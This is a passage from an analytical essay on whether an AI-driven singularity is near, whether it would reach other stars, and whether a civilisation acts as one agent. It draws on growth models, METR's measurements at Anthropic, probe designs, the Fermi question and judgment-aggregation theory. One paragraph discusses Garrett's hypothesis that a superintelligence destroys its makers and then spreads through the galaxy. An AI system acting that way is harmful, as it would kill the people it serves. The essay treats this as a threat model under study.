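The choice of events can also create the pattern. Suppose the list has just three events: farming in about 9500 BC, writing in about 3200 BC and the early Greek philosophers in about 500 BC. The gaps are 6,300 and 2,700 years, so the second is 2.33 times shorter than the first. If the gaps keep shrinking at that rate, the series reaches its limit in about 1525. Replacing the philosophers with the spread of ironworking in about 1200 BC, which is at least as good a candidate, moves the limit to about 270 BC. Changing one event matters less in a list of nineteen, but whoever draws up the list still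 decides whether the Cambrian explosion counts as one event or several, and whether the internet counts. Someone who looks for a similar number of events on each scale of time, from billions of years down to decades, will always find a limit close to their own day.

### Chaisson's many singularities

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) measures the rate at which energy flows through each kilogram of a system, instead of listing turning points. He takes this rate as a sign of the system's complexity. It is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain, 50 for human society as a whole and 2,700 for a jumbo jet.

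His figures for human societies do show faster-than-exponential growth. Hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago used about 3 watts per kilogram of people, farmers 10,000 years ago used 10, industrial societies about two centuries ago used 50, and the richest countries today use 200. Power use per kilogram therefore grew by an average of about 0.0004 per cent a year between the hunter-gatherers and the farmers, 0.016 per cent between the farmers and the industrial societies, and 0.7 per cent since then.

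Chaisson still denies that the coming technological singularity is special. He uses "singularity" to mean a major evolutionary milestone, and counts the first stars, the origin of life, multicellular organisms and language among the earlier ones. He thinks another is near, but finds no evidence that it has "singular import or uniqueness". This is a good reply to anyone who argues from acceleration alone, because if change has been speeding up for billions of years, its acceleration now isn't evidence that this decade matters more than others.

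Chaisson also observes that many systems grow quickly and then level off, following an S-shaped curve. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and a chain of S-curves can look like one long acceleration. He thinks the growth of human society and machines may already be slowing.

Chaisson's measure of complexity, watts per kilogram, also has problems. It ranks cycling as four times as complex as playing the violin. Theodore Modis, in a comment printed with the chapter, doubts that anyone will accept that a jet engine is 1,000 times as complex as a mammal. Chaisson himself says the measure doesn't track intelligence, so we couldn't infer much about AI if it levelled off.

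### When AI research speeds up AI research

For AI, the quantity to watch is algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, training a model of the same ability takes half as much computing power. In one standard model of innovation, by the economist Charles Jones, A grows at a rate proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β). Here L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much more a larger workforce discovers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

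As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Then A can replace L in the formula:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

So p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1. That ratio is the returns parameter, r, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. AI research can keep accelerating with no extra chips or people if r is above 1, but the acceleration fades if r is below 1.

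Progress can be very fast even if it eventually fizzles out. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation with r at 0.7, in which fully automating AI research still produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year, with no growth in computing power. The distinction between fast progress and a singularity matters because people call both an "intelligence explosion". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses the term for years of progress compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for abilities that become infinite in finite time.

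"Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) note that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it in *When AI builds itself* to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people, and says "We are not there yet".

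Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask what it would take for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. AI doesn't have to replace every researcher for this to happen. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms. The strength of that loop is the product of three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

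- The return to research, which is r. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put it at about 1.
- The gain in ability from better algorithms. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests. The number is about 6.5, meaning that a tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 points.
- The gain in research productivity from each extra point of ability. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

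They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the real gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although they think it has been getting stronger.

That number is unreliable. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose", and a different estimate of algorithmic progress easily reverses the result. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. On that estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent a point, which the same 9 per cent exceeds. With an estimate of 2.5 times a year for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The technology writer Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*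 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Published estimates therefore disagree about how far away the threshold is, and some plausible inputs imply that it has already been crossed.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model has two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which looks like runaway growth until the other step makes up most of the cost. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could have the same effect. AI might also get much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at the rest of the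 economy's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will make progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

The loop could also close across several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. In that case, a singularity could arise among rival companies that read one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

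### What the 2026 measurements show

One popular measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take from a second to about eight hours, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, so they double roughly every three and a half months instead of every seven or eight.

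This is very fast, but one speed-up from one exponential to another is far from a finite-time singularity, in which the doubling time would keep shrinking. The same article forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The measure can also overstate progress, because a model that completed half of even the longest tasks would have an infinite time horizon, though its abilities would still be finite.

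Better evidence comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff, and reported on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but regards that figure as very uncertain.

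The estimate has gone up with each new set of data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by a steady pace, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule that out.

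That makes the unreleased models the most important part of the evidence, and outsiders can't examine them. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. METR allows for a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

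Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave much bigger numbers, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey in an earlier risk report. Even a real gain in individual productivity could be larger than the gain in overall progress. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up the research work but doesn't by itself supply more chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Doubling overall progress would therefore require research work to go much more than twice as fast.

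The evidence that AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic seems fairly strong. It is much less clear whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. People still direct the work and mostly use the models as assistants.

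### Telling a singularity from fast growth

A doubled growth rate has two possible explanations, which imply very different futures. AI tools may have raised the rate once, so that growth is still exponential but faster (a higher k). Or the rate may rise with every further gain in ability (p above 1).

The next year should help to show whether growth is approaching a singularity or has settled at a higher pace. Suppose the growth rate doubled over the year to October 2026 because the models got better, and that this link continues to hold. A second improvement of the same size would then take six months, until about April 2027, and a third would take three months. The improvements would converge on October 2027, as Panov's turning points converge on 2004. If the pace has only settled at a higher level, the second improvement will take about another year. This is only an illustration, since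 nobody has shown that the growth rate tracks ability so closely, but it gives a date by which a strong version of the timing claim would visibly fail.

Good evidence for that version would have to show the growth rate rising over several successive doublings, on a measure that doesn't run out of hard questions. The rise would also have to remain after researchers subtracted the effects of more chips and staff. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic's compute is still growing, so nobody has yet seen the loop run on its own. AI companies are unlikely to freeze their spending for an experiment, but they could publish how their research budgets divide between people, experiments and AI labour, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

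Much of the evidence people offer for a singularity shows only that growth is fast. GovAI reports that AI systems did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. That measures AI's share of the work, but a company could automate all of its research and still have r below 1. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argues from six days of results in November, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Even if the proof holds up, six days of results can't show whether the growth rate rises with ability.

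Fast growth could still transform the world without reaching a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to fit so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. That forecast doesn't require anything to become infinite, and it could come true with r at 0.7. If "singularity" just means a very steep curve, as Altman seems to use the word, the measurements from 2026 already support the claim about timing. They don't yet support the claim that growth has begun to sustain its own acceleration.

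## Checking whether the event would be of interstellar scale

Even if growth on Earth did reach a singularity, three things would have to hold for it to matter across interstellar distances:

- machines can reach other stars and build there;
- some person, group or machine would choose to send them;
- no other civilisation has already settled the region.

Signals could also have effects at interstellar distances without any settlers. In that case the last condition is reversed, since a message needs somebody to receive it.

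### Filling the universe or listening to it

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divides the history of evolution into six epochs. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outwards until the universe "wakes up". Three years earlier, in *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) predicted that computing would grow inwards, through ever smaller components, and outwards, through ever more matter. He calculated that it would use nearly all the matter and energy of the solar system by some time in the 22nd century, and then spread at up to the speed of light. In an interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) called this a purely physical process in which our intelligence absorbs whatever matter it meets.

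Kurzweil thinks intelligence could fill the whole universe within 300 years if there is a way round the speed of light, which he calls a conjecture. Computing capacity grows a thousandfold each decade, so thirty decades would multiply it by 10⁹⁰, and the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. This calculation only extends a trend in computer manufacturing for three centuries.

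If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation's frontier can advance by at most one light-year a year. At that speed, the volume inside it after t years is proportional to t³, so it grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. Once a civilisation had got all it could out of each kilogram of matter, it could grow only by spreading, so its percentage growth rate would fall over time, whereas in a finite-time singularity that rate rises without limit.

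Panov, by contrast, argues in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* that a civilisation can survive its singularity only by learning restraint, both in war and in its use of resources. It would not have time to prepare for rapid expansion into space, and its people might oppose huge engineering projects there on ethical grounds. He sees an early sign of this attitude in how carefully space agencies sterilise Mars probes. Science would also slow down as each discovery cost more. A civilisation short of new knowledge and confined to one star would have good reasons to listen for others, and to pass on whatever it heard along with its own history and art. Once most messages reached at least one civilisation that relayed them, the shared archive, which Panov calls the galactic cultural field, could outlive everyone who had contributed to it.

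He expects the field to become a "single umbrella-civilization" that evolves by its own laws, which sounds much like the unity claim. But the field doesn't need two-way contact, so a member might never communicate with the civilisations whose records it copied. Members could share the field without becoming one agent, much as authors in many countries share a literature.

Kurzweil needs an empty region and Panov needs neighbours, so a signal from another star would support Panov and count heavily against Kurzweil.

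### Whether machines could make the journey

The most detailed case that they could comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They ask what known physics allows and what future engineers might plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that any task people can do, they can automate. The plan then goes like this:

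1. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers machines that dig up the planet and throw the material into space.
2. Factories turn half the material into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to speed up the digging. Each batch takes five years. Because power grows exponentially, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it goes in the last four.
3. The collectors power electromagnetic guns, which fire probes straight at their targets.
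4. Each probe slows down with its own rocket and lands a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and much else from local rock.

"Eternity in Six Hours" puts the replicator's mass at 30 grams. This isn't absurd, since an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak tree. The paper also gives an upper limit of 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

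They aim at other galaxies as well as other stars, and their results for the 30-gram replicator depend on the rocket:

| Rocket used to slow down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
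| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

In the fusion row, sending two probes to each galaxy takes about 1.5 billion probes at 9 × 10²⁰ joules each, or 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules in all. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors deliver a third of that and the guns waste half of what they receive, 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts are left to move the probes. The launches then take about 21,600 seconds, the six hours in the paper's title. With the 500-tonne replicator, they would take 11,400 years.

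Settling the Milky Way alone would take longer than the launch figures suggest, because most of the time would be spent travelling. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky estimates about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, but thinks this is probably far too long. Armstrong and Sandberg cite earlier estimates of 50 million to a billion years for slow starships. At half the speed of light, a probe could cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years. All these times are short compared with the age of the galaxy, but even the shortest is about forty times as long as recorded history.

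### Steps nobody has shown

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, taken apart even a small asteroid, or launched anything at a hundredth of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausible "over the next few millennia", so their paper supports the view that interstellar settlement is possible, but not that it will begin soon.

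"Eternity in Six Hours" identifies the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as the weakest assumptions in its design. If the fission rocket got half as much energy from its uranium as the paper assumes, the paper's formula implies that it would have to weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of 31. Dust matters because a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The paper allows 40 probes for each galaxy so that one should get through. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of the dust, and if there were ten times as much, the farthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each. Space inside the Milky Way is dustier than the space between galaxies, and the paper acknowledges that launching straight from the Sun to other galaxies may not be feasible.

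Interstellar scale doesn't require reaching other galaxies, though, and nearby stars are much easier to reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip to the nearest star would take a little over forty years. By the same formula, a fission probe for that trip would weigh less than half a kilogram, although nobody knows how to make a nuclear rocket that small. With a 500-tonne replicator, the probe would weigh over 6,000 tonnes, and launching it would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about ten years. So for nearby stars, most of the difficulty lies in the replicator.

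Published mass estimates differ widely. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, estimate that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s, against 30 grams for Armstrong and Sandberg's entire replicator. They also say engineers have neglected how to protect an AI from radiation on a long flight and how AI would manage self-replication. A probe that only surveys a planet could manage with limited AI. One that founds a settlement would have to mine, manufacture and improvise on its own in a place nobody has visited, because advice from Earth would arrive years late.

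General AI would therefore remove one obstacle to interstellar settlement. It might help remove the others by speeding up engineering, but someone would still have to build and test the machines, and a test flight to another star takes decades no matter how capable the designers are.

### Whether anybody would send them

Armstrong and Sandberg object to the common suggestion that advanced civilisations would lose interest in expansion, because it assumes that everybody in the civilisation has the same motives. Some groups would want to settle space for its own sake, and others to escape from whoever was in charge. The rulers might then send "police probes" ahead to stop them. A cautious civilisation might spread out to survive a nearby supernova or a war, or to keep rivals from getting there first. As energy became more plentiful, smaller and smaller groups would have enough for a launch.

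This is a good argument against Panov's scenario, in which restraint has to hold for every group in nearly every civilisation. Panov allows for rare exceptions, but one exception that copied itself could fill a galaxy. The argument is weaker if a civilisation has a single controlling power, because that power could forbid launches if it had no wish to expand. So the second condition is easier to meet if the unity claim is false, unless the single power would itself want to spread.

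The settlers' character would depend on how they travelled. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that settlers who hop from star to star would evolve towards reckless speed, with little concern for what they left behind. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that this needs many generations of colonies. If probes fly directly to their targets, there might be only two steps between the home system and the farthest colony, so settlers would have far less opportunity to evolve in that way.

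### What the silent sky shows

The Fermi question is why, if expansion is so easy, nobody seems to have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg make this harder to answer. They estimate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies.

Kurzweil uses the silence to argue that we are probably alone. If there were millions of civilisations, many would be millions or billions of years ahead of us. He thinks it takes only a few centuries to get from Charles Babbage's mechanical computers to filling the surrounding region with intelligence, so we should see the results. He finds it hard to believe that all of them would be hiding. He concludes that we are "in the lead". He answers the objection that this would be an incredible coincidence by saying that if we were not in the lead, we would not be here to discuss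 it.

The figure of a few centuries is the weak point. Silence shows that civilisations are not both common and expansive, but it doesn't show which half is wrong. Suppose we start by assuming that civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare and that, independently, expansion is equally likely to be easy or practically impossible. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of a quarter. The silent sky rules out "common and easy" and leaves the other three with a third each. The chance that expansion is easy falls from a half to a third, while the chance that it is easy and the region is empty rises from a quarter to a third. So silence slightly supports the scale claim as a whole, even though it counts against the claim that machines can reach the stars.

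The result depends heavily on how common civilisations were likely to be. The usual tool for estimating this is the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets where life begins, and then by the time a civilisation stays detectable. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord pointed out that some of these numbers are uncertain by many powers of ten, so a single best guess for each is misleading. Instead, they repeatedly drew each number at random from its plausible range. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) reports that about 30 per cent of the results had nobody else in the Milky Way when the three researchers used values from the published literature, and that the share was higher when they used their own ranges.

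The galaxy could well be empty apart from us even when the average estimate of the number of civilisations is high. Say there is a one-in-three chance that life almost never begins, and otherwise the galaxy has 1,500 civilisations. The average is 1,000, but we still have a one-in-three chance of being alone. On this analysis the silence isn't very surprising, and the third condition has a fair chance of being true without any special explanation.

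De Visscher ran a similar simulation with separate entries for biological and artificial intelligence. In the base case, there was a 48 per cent chance that detectable AI dominated the Milky Way, a 16 per cent chance that detectable biological intelligence did, and a 36 per cent chance that neither did. When he made the origin of life much less likely, the chance that neither dominated rose to about 95 per cent. Nobody knows how easily life begins, so these percentages mostly reflect the input ranges he chose.

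Hanson and several colleagues later modelled civilisations that expand quickly and stop others from arising in the space they take. Advanced life becomes more likely as a planet ages, so humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. In the model, expanding civilisations eventually take the places where latecomers could have evolved, so civilisations like ours have to appear before then. The model is also compatible with our seeing no sign of other civilisations. If an expansion started 100 million light-years away and moved at 99 per cent of the speed of light, its frontier would arrive only about a million years after the first light from it. The model implies that a civilisation from Earth could spread a very long way through space that is now unoccupied, but would eventually meet others.

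A darker explanation comes from the astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. A great filter is an obstacle that stops nearly all life from becoming a lasting, visible civilisation. He suggests that civilisations develop superintelligence before they can live on several planets, and that it, or a war fought with AI, destroys them within 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the origin of life and intelligence, his version of the Drake equation comes down to

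N ≈ 0.01 × L

where N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that use radio and L is how many years they last on average. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is one or two.

If Garrett is right, the singularity would be a disaster on Earth that nobody elsewhere noticed, so the timing claim could be true even though the scale claim was false. But his filter has to stop almost every civilisation. If one in a thousand got through and lasted a billion years, the average L would be about a million years and N about 10,000. The filter also has to stop the machines. Garrett says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spread through the galaxy, so a superintelligence that killed its makers could still settle the stars. A war that destroyed both would work better as a filter, but it would have to happen in nearly every civilisation.

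The lack of signals can also be misleading because people have barely looked. Garrett points out that today's radio telescopes see only a small part of the sky at a time and would probably miss a handful of civilisations. Panov's civilisations would use narrow beams, which we could detect only if one happened to point at us. Armstrong and Sandberg think we probably wouldn't notice a single star surrounded by solar collectors in a distant galaxy. We have good evidence that there are no huge engineering projects across the whole Milky Way, but only poor evidence that there are no quiet civilisations nearby.

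### Whether our place in time is special

Karnofsky argues that we live at a strange moment in galactic history whatever we believe about AI. He thinks the technology to spread through the galaxy could arrive this century. A more conservative person might expect it to take 500 years, or even 100,000 years of collapse and recovery. If a one-kilometre line represented the 13.8 billion years since the universe began, 100,000 years would cover about seven millimetres. So even on the conservative view, we live just before civilisation spreads through a nearly lifeless galaxy.

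A sceptic can say that galactic settlement will never happen. Karnofsky lists many possible reasons, including technical limits, lack of interest, extinction and aliens who got there first, and gives them a combined probability of more than 50 per cent. He calls the sceptic's view "wild" only if it is held with near certainty. This is fair, but it makes his title stronger than his argument, since someone who puts the chance of settlement at 20 per cent isn't claiming anything wild. The conservative view also gives little support to the claim about timing. If settlement begins in 100,000 years, the special period includes all of recorded history, and our time is barely more special than that of the pharaohs.

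*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) considers the stronger claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. MacAskill measures influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly. If people settle even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance that we are among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, before looking at any evidence. With only a hundred trillion future people, the chance would still be one in a hundred million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favoured the claim by about ten million to one. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance favours its hypothesis by about three to one. MacAskill thinks informal arguments about the future of AI are hardly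 stronger than that.

MacAskill adds that the conclusion should make us suspicious of our own reasoning. A minister in ancient China urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was the "one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill also argues that influence has grown as people learned more, so it should keep growing. Somebody in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to pass their money on to us, and we might do better to pass ours on too.

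The first argument wrongly treats us as a random sample from all of history. We already know that we were born before anyone had settled another star, as were all of the roughly 100 billion people born so far. If the million most influential people in all of history belong to this group, the chance of being one of them is about one in 100,000, ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's starting figure. The disagreement should be about whether influence is concentrated that early. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejects both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

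Karnofsky and MacAskill can both be right. We could live in a rare period on the galactic timeline without having unusual power over what follows, because we might not know what to do or because people in 2300 might have better opportunities. MacAskill accepts that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but thinks many of them apply just as well to the next few centuries. His argument counts against inferring from the size of the galaxy that this decade must be decisive, because the larger the future is, the more evidence that claim needs.

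### "Could have interstellar effects" and "is an interstellar event now"

It seems reasonable that a singularity on Earth could have interstellar effects. Known physics appears to allow travel between stars, at least some groups would probably want to attempt it, and there's a fair chance that nobody is in the way. The main doubt is whether anyone can build a replicator light and tough enough to send.

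The claim that the event is already interstellar is much harder to defend, because work in AI laboratories has so far changed nothing outside the solar system. If a singularity had begun on Earth in October 2026, the news could not reach the nearest star before early 2031, and there is no sign of anyone living there to receive it.

Someone might instead mean that the event is the first step of an interstellar process, as the first living cell was the first step towards forests. Whether this is true depends on later events. If the machines never leave, or a war destroys them, the event will have been local. The choices people make now might decide which of these happens, and Karnofsky thinks that whoever runs the expansion could fix its values for billions of years. That would be a reason to be careful now, but it wouldn't show that the expansion had begun.

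The most important evidence for the stronger claim would be a factory on the Moon or an asteroid that built a working copy of itself without parts from Earth, since the rest of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan depends on it. A probe that reached even one per cent of the speed of light would also support the claim. More AI progress on Earth, however fast, would only make the factory and the probe easier to design.

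## Testing whether a civilisation is one agent

A self-copying factory on the Moon would show that a civilisation could spread, but not whether it was one entity or many. Agency is probably the easiest of the four meanings of "one entity" to test. Philosophers and economists have long tested whether firms, courts and states are agents, and their tests can also be tried on a whole civilisation.

### Two tests for an agent

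The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions, which build on his earlier work with Philip Pettit. An agent must have:

- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs;
- states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals;
- the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

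A company can meet all three conditions. Its accounts and market reports describe its situation, its business plan sets targets, and its staff carry out the plan. The conditions don't require a brain or experiences, and *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016) tentatively argues that group agents are not conscious.

Daniel Dennett proposed a looser test. Something is an agent if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as if it had beliefs and goals, whatever is going on inside it. A dog passes, but the solar system fails because physics predicts its behaviour better.

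List sees no conflict between the two tests, and they give the same answer for a firm. They can differ for something as loosely organised as a civilisation. An observer on a distant planet could have watched the Earth from 1800 to 2000 and guessed that it "wanted" to use more energy. She would have predicted a lot correctly, including the move from wood to coal and then to oil, the drilling under the sea, and the quick recovery after two world wars. By Dennett's test, the Earth looks like one agent with one goal. But nobody ever set that goal for the Earth as a whole; billions of people wanted warm houses, and thousands of firms wanted profits.

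You can apply Dennett's test from outside, to something too large or too alien to inspect. It also allows for an agent whose beliefs are spread over many places, as a firm's are. But List's conditions are better at separating a goal from a trend. If the Earth had the goal of using more energy, it would resist an invention that heated houses with half the fuel, whereas people who only wanted warm houses would buy it.

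List also argues that if the best social science can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it really is one. Firms and states meet this test. Pedestrians on a street don't, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but still decide individually.

This argument currently counts against treating the whole Earth as one agent. Scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. A model with humanity as the only player would explain much less, because it would imply that one agent was threatening itself with nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks the Earth has since become one agent should be able to name something it did that makes no sense as the work of several agents.

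### When three blocs vote

An agent's beliefs also have to be consistent, or it can't act on them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. Each vote might look sensible by itself, but if the party rejects the spending cuts, it may be unable to keep all its promises.

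They require such a group's judgments to respond to what its members think and to be rational as a set. By a judgment they mean a yes or no to a proposition, not a degree of confidence or a preference.

Suppose a civilisation of three blocs has to decide whether to pause development of more powerful AI. All three agree that they should pause if and only if the risk is serious and a pause would reduce it.

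| | The risk is serious | A pause would reduce it | So we should pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every bloc's views are consistent. But if the civilisation adopts the majority view in each column, it believes that the risk is serious, that a pause would reduce the risk, and that it should not pause.

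Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. A majority of three judges may accept each point even though only one judge accepts both and finds him liable. The defendant then loses if the court votes on each point separately, but wins if it votes directly on liability. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons together.

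The mismatch can be more extreme if the blocs add a third premise, that the world can afford a pause, and each bloc rejects a different one of the three. Each premise then passes by two votes to one, but all three blocs vote against the pause.

The contradiction can also arise fairly often. If three blocs decided the original two premises by tossing coins, it would turn up in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent of the time. With thousands of voters, the figure would approach 25 per cent, because both premises would win about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the voters, well short of a majority, would accept both. Real voters don't toss coins, and the contradiction gets rarer if those who accept one premise tend to accept the other.

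### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments of the group, and set three conditions for it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views the members might hold, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
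- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

A rational set of judgments here is complete, meaning that for every proposition at issue it includes either the proposition or its negation. It is also consistent, meaning that it never includes both, and deductively closed, meaning that it includes every proposition at issue that follows from the rest of the set.

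The theorem is that no rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. It holds for any group of two or more members whose agenda includes two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

The three blocs show why. Anonymity and systematicity together require the rule to treat propositions with the same number of supporters alike. "The risk is serious" and "a pause would reduce it" each have two supporters, and so does "those two claims are not both true", which blocs B and C support. The rule must therefore accept all three or reject all three.

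If the group accepts the denial that both claims are true, it contradicts itself. If it rejects that denial, completeness forces it to accept that both claims are true. It must then also accept that the risk is serious, which it has already rejected.

The proof also covers rules other than majority voting. A rule that required two-thirds support would fail, as would one that let the minority win. For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add pairs of members who cancel each other out, one accepting both premises and the other rejecting both. For groups with an even number, they can construct a tie between "both are true" and its denial.

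List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, since there may be good reasons to treat some propositions differently from others. Later theorists have replaced it with other conditions and proved similar results.

### The ways out and what they cost

Real groups reach decisions, so they must give up at least one condition on the rule or one part of rationality. List and Pettit consider giving up each of the six in turn.

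A group can do without universal domain if its members agree enough. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Majority voting then always gives a rational result, which is the set of views held by the member in the middle. The three blocs can't stand in such a line. Bloc A is alone in its view on whether to pause, bloc B on whether a pause would work, and bloc C on the risk, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. If bloc C came to doubt that a pause would work, the blocs could stand in the order A, B, C, and the civilisation would adopt bloc B's views. But somebody has to bring the members' opinions closer together first, and discussion sometimes drives them further apart.

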